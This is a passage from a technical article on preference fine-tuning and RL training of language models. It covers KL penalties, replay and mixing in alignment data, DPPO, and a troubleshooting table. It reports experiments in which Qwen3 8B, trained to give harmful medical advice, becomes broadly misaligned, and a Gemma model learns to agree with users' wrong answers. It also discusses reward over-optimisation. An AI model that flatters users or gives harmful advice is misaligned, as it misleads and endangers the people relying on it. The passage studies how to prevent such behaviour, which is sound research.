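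Neither team trained on human preferences. If the finding also holds for them, a DPO developer could have the current model write new response pairs every epoch and then have them labelled. That costs more than reusing a fixed dataset, and using a reward model to label the pairs brings back the risk of over-optimisation.

### Mixing in data to keep aligned behaviour

A model can also become less honest or cautious during fine-tuning, and a developer might try to prevent this by mixing in examples of good behaviour. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this approach with deliberately small sets of such examples, since no real dataset could cover every situation in which a model might misbehave.

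Researchers first trained Qwen3 8B to give harmful medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. They tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine, to test whether a developer can teach one behaviour without changing others. To protect general behaviour, they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

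Mixing in these examples without extra weight didn't help, and general alignment fell slightly. The model overfitted to the examples without keeping the broader behaviour they represented. Giving them more weight protected general alignment, but the model learned the medical task less well, which corresponds to moving along the curve in the invented example.

A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off than mixing, as did DPO with pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. The KL penalty also did better than the next-token loss in the replay experiments by Marek and colleagues.

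In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems in which the user sometimes proposed an answer and the assistant confirmed it. The proposed answers were always right, but the model still learned to agree with wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. A KL penalty again looked promising. Gradient projection, which removes from each update the part that would change the loss on the alignment examples, gave the best trade-off. Results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

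The choice of examples mattered in both experiments. A larger and more varied safety dataset protected Qwen better than the 300 examples. Gemma still agreed with wrong answers to mathematics problems unless the examples covered the same kind of mathematics. Both experiments used supervised training on data that obviously encouraged bad behaviour, so the size of the effects may not carry over to preference training. But a developer who mixes in alignment data should test aligned behaviour on prompts that look nothing like that data, because a falling loss on the examples could be overfitting.

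### Why some recipes drop the KL penalty

Several recent recipes instead remove one safeguard, the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a programming model that learns from long interactions with software through reinforcement learning, with generation and training running at the same time. According to Lambert, its developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". The Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 also omit it.

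*TMax* (2026) presents a recipe for training models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with a reward based only on the outcome of the task. A 9-billion-parameter model reached 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ahead of much larger models from earlier work. Lambert, who worked on the recipe, says the team tested a small KL penalty and found that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the penalty to zero. He doesn't mention the models' prior abilities, so we can't tell from his account whether the penalty would have protected them.

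The main danger in these recipes is that the model diverges from the version that generated its training data, not from the version at the start of the run. A single task can take more than 20 turns, and the weights may change before it ends. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. If their log-probabilities differ by 0.001 nats per token, always in the same direction, the gap is 0.2 nats over a 200-token reply but 20 nats over a 20,000-token session. In TMax, instability grew once tasks went past 10 turns, and tasks with fewer than five turns showed none.

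A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't address this directly. The newer remedies leave out tokens on which the generating and training models disagree too much. One of them, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), replaces PPO's limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one with a limit based on the change in probability itself. If a rare token goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the ratio is 3, although the model has barely changed. If a common token falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is close to 1, but DPPO treats this as the larger change.

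*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives separate evidence that this kind of divergence matters. It trained models from scratch with GRPO and penalised divergence from the policy that generated each batch. When the reward came only at the end of a task, errors increased during training if the penalty was left out.

The usual penalty is easier to drop when rewards are checkable, because a program that checks a mathematical answer is harder to exploit than a reward model. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty from runs on Qwen3 1.7B made little difference to scores on five mathematics benchmarks. However, those benchmarks test the trained skill and don't measure whether the model has kept other abilities, such as translation.

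Such a test can miss damage to prior abilities, as the experiment by Lai and colleagues shows. Without the KL penalty, GRPO scored almost as well on the seven trained tasks as with it, but later tasks in the sequence needed several restarts from earlier checkpoints. The model had also started describing objects that weren't there, which accuracy on the trained tasks did not reveal. Its POPE score fell from 86.6 to 74.2 when the prompt asked for reasoning, although it rose when the prompt did not.

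A checkable reward gives a developer less reason to stop early or keep a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. The model can still forget prior abilities, so the developer still needs to test them, and a supervised term is still useful if the tests show a decline. For long tool use, the developer also needs to control differences between the model that generates the outputs and the model being trained. When a learned reward model supplies the score, there is still reason to keep the KL penalty, since Ackermann and colleagues found that it helped in that setting even with early stopping.

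### An order of work

The remedies affect one another, so it helps to introduce them one at a time, starting with those that need the least extra machinery.

1. **Measure the reference model.** Record its baseline scores for quality and prior abilities, then set the largest acceptable loss and the smallest useful win rate.
2. **Set the learning rate.** Keep the standard KL penalty, leave out any supervised term, and compare the rates at equal gain.
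3. **Choose the stopping point.** Evaluate several checkpoints from the best run. If one meets both requirements, the work is finished.
4. **Add a supervised term only for a demonstrated loss.** Read the newly wrong answers first, and try averaging the weights, since it needs no training. If the loss remains, choose text that exercises the missing ability.
5. **Retune the settings together.** The supervised term changes the best learning rate and the best stopping point, so the values from the earlier steps are only starting points.

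The fourth step comes late because a supervised term can lengthen training and make the model less truthful, as the pretraining mix did in InstructGPT. A developer who adds the term at the start may also never learn whether the model needed it.

Testing three learning rates with each of three supervised-loss weights takes nine runs. Saving ten checkpoints per run produces 90 models, too many for people to judge. Automatic tests can eliminate every checkpoint that another beats on both preference gains and retention of prior abilities, and people can judge the few that remain.

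Some problems have a recognisable symptom:

| Symptom | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence jumps and reward swings wildly early in the run | Learning rate too high | Lower the rate |
| KL divergence stays near zero and quality is still rising at the end | Learning rate too low or run too short | Extend the run |
| Training reward rises while outside judgments get worse | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
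| Loss rises on held-out pairs but falls on training pairs | Memorisation | Use fewer epochs or more varied pairs |
| Win rate rises while skills absent from the preference data decline | Forgetting | Compare learning rates at equal gain, then add suitable text |
| Benchmark scores fall sharply, but the responses contain correct answers | Changed answer format | Check the scoring, then the format of the training data |
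| Chosen responses lose probability and new answers change meaning | Likelihood displacement | Remove near-identical pairs |
| Answers copy stock phrases from the chosen responses | Supervised weight too large | Reduce the weight |
| PPO responses suddenly get shorter or stop mid-sentence, and reward drops | Training collapse | Restart from an earlier checkpoint |
| Training fails only on tasks with many turns | Mismatch between the generating and training models | Compare their token probabilities |

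Lin and colleagues observed the collapse in the ninth row while training with PPO. The loss of the critic, a second network that predicts future reward, rose sharply before or during each collapse. Going back three rounds and restarting the critic led to a much higher reward, but the policy usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 rounds. Restarting therefore gives researchers time to find the cause, but a higher KL penalty or a lower learning rate may still be necessary.

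When preference fine-tuning weakens a prior ability, changing one setting at a time helps to identify the cause. If a model's translation score has fallen by 7 points when its win rate reaches 66%, the developer can repeat the run at a third of the learning rate until the win rate reaches 66% again. A much smaller drop in translation would mean that the original learning rate was too high, while the same drop would suggest that the data or the objective caused it.
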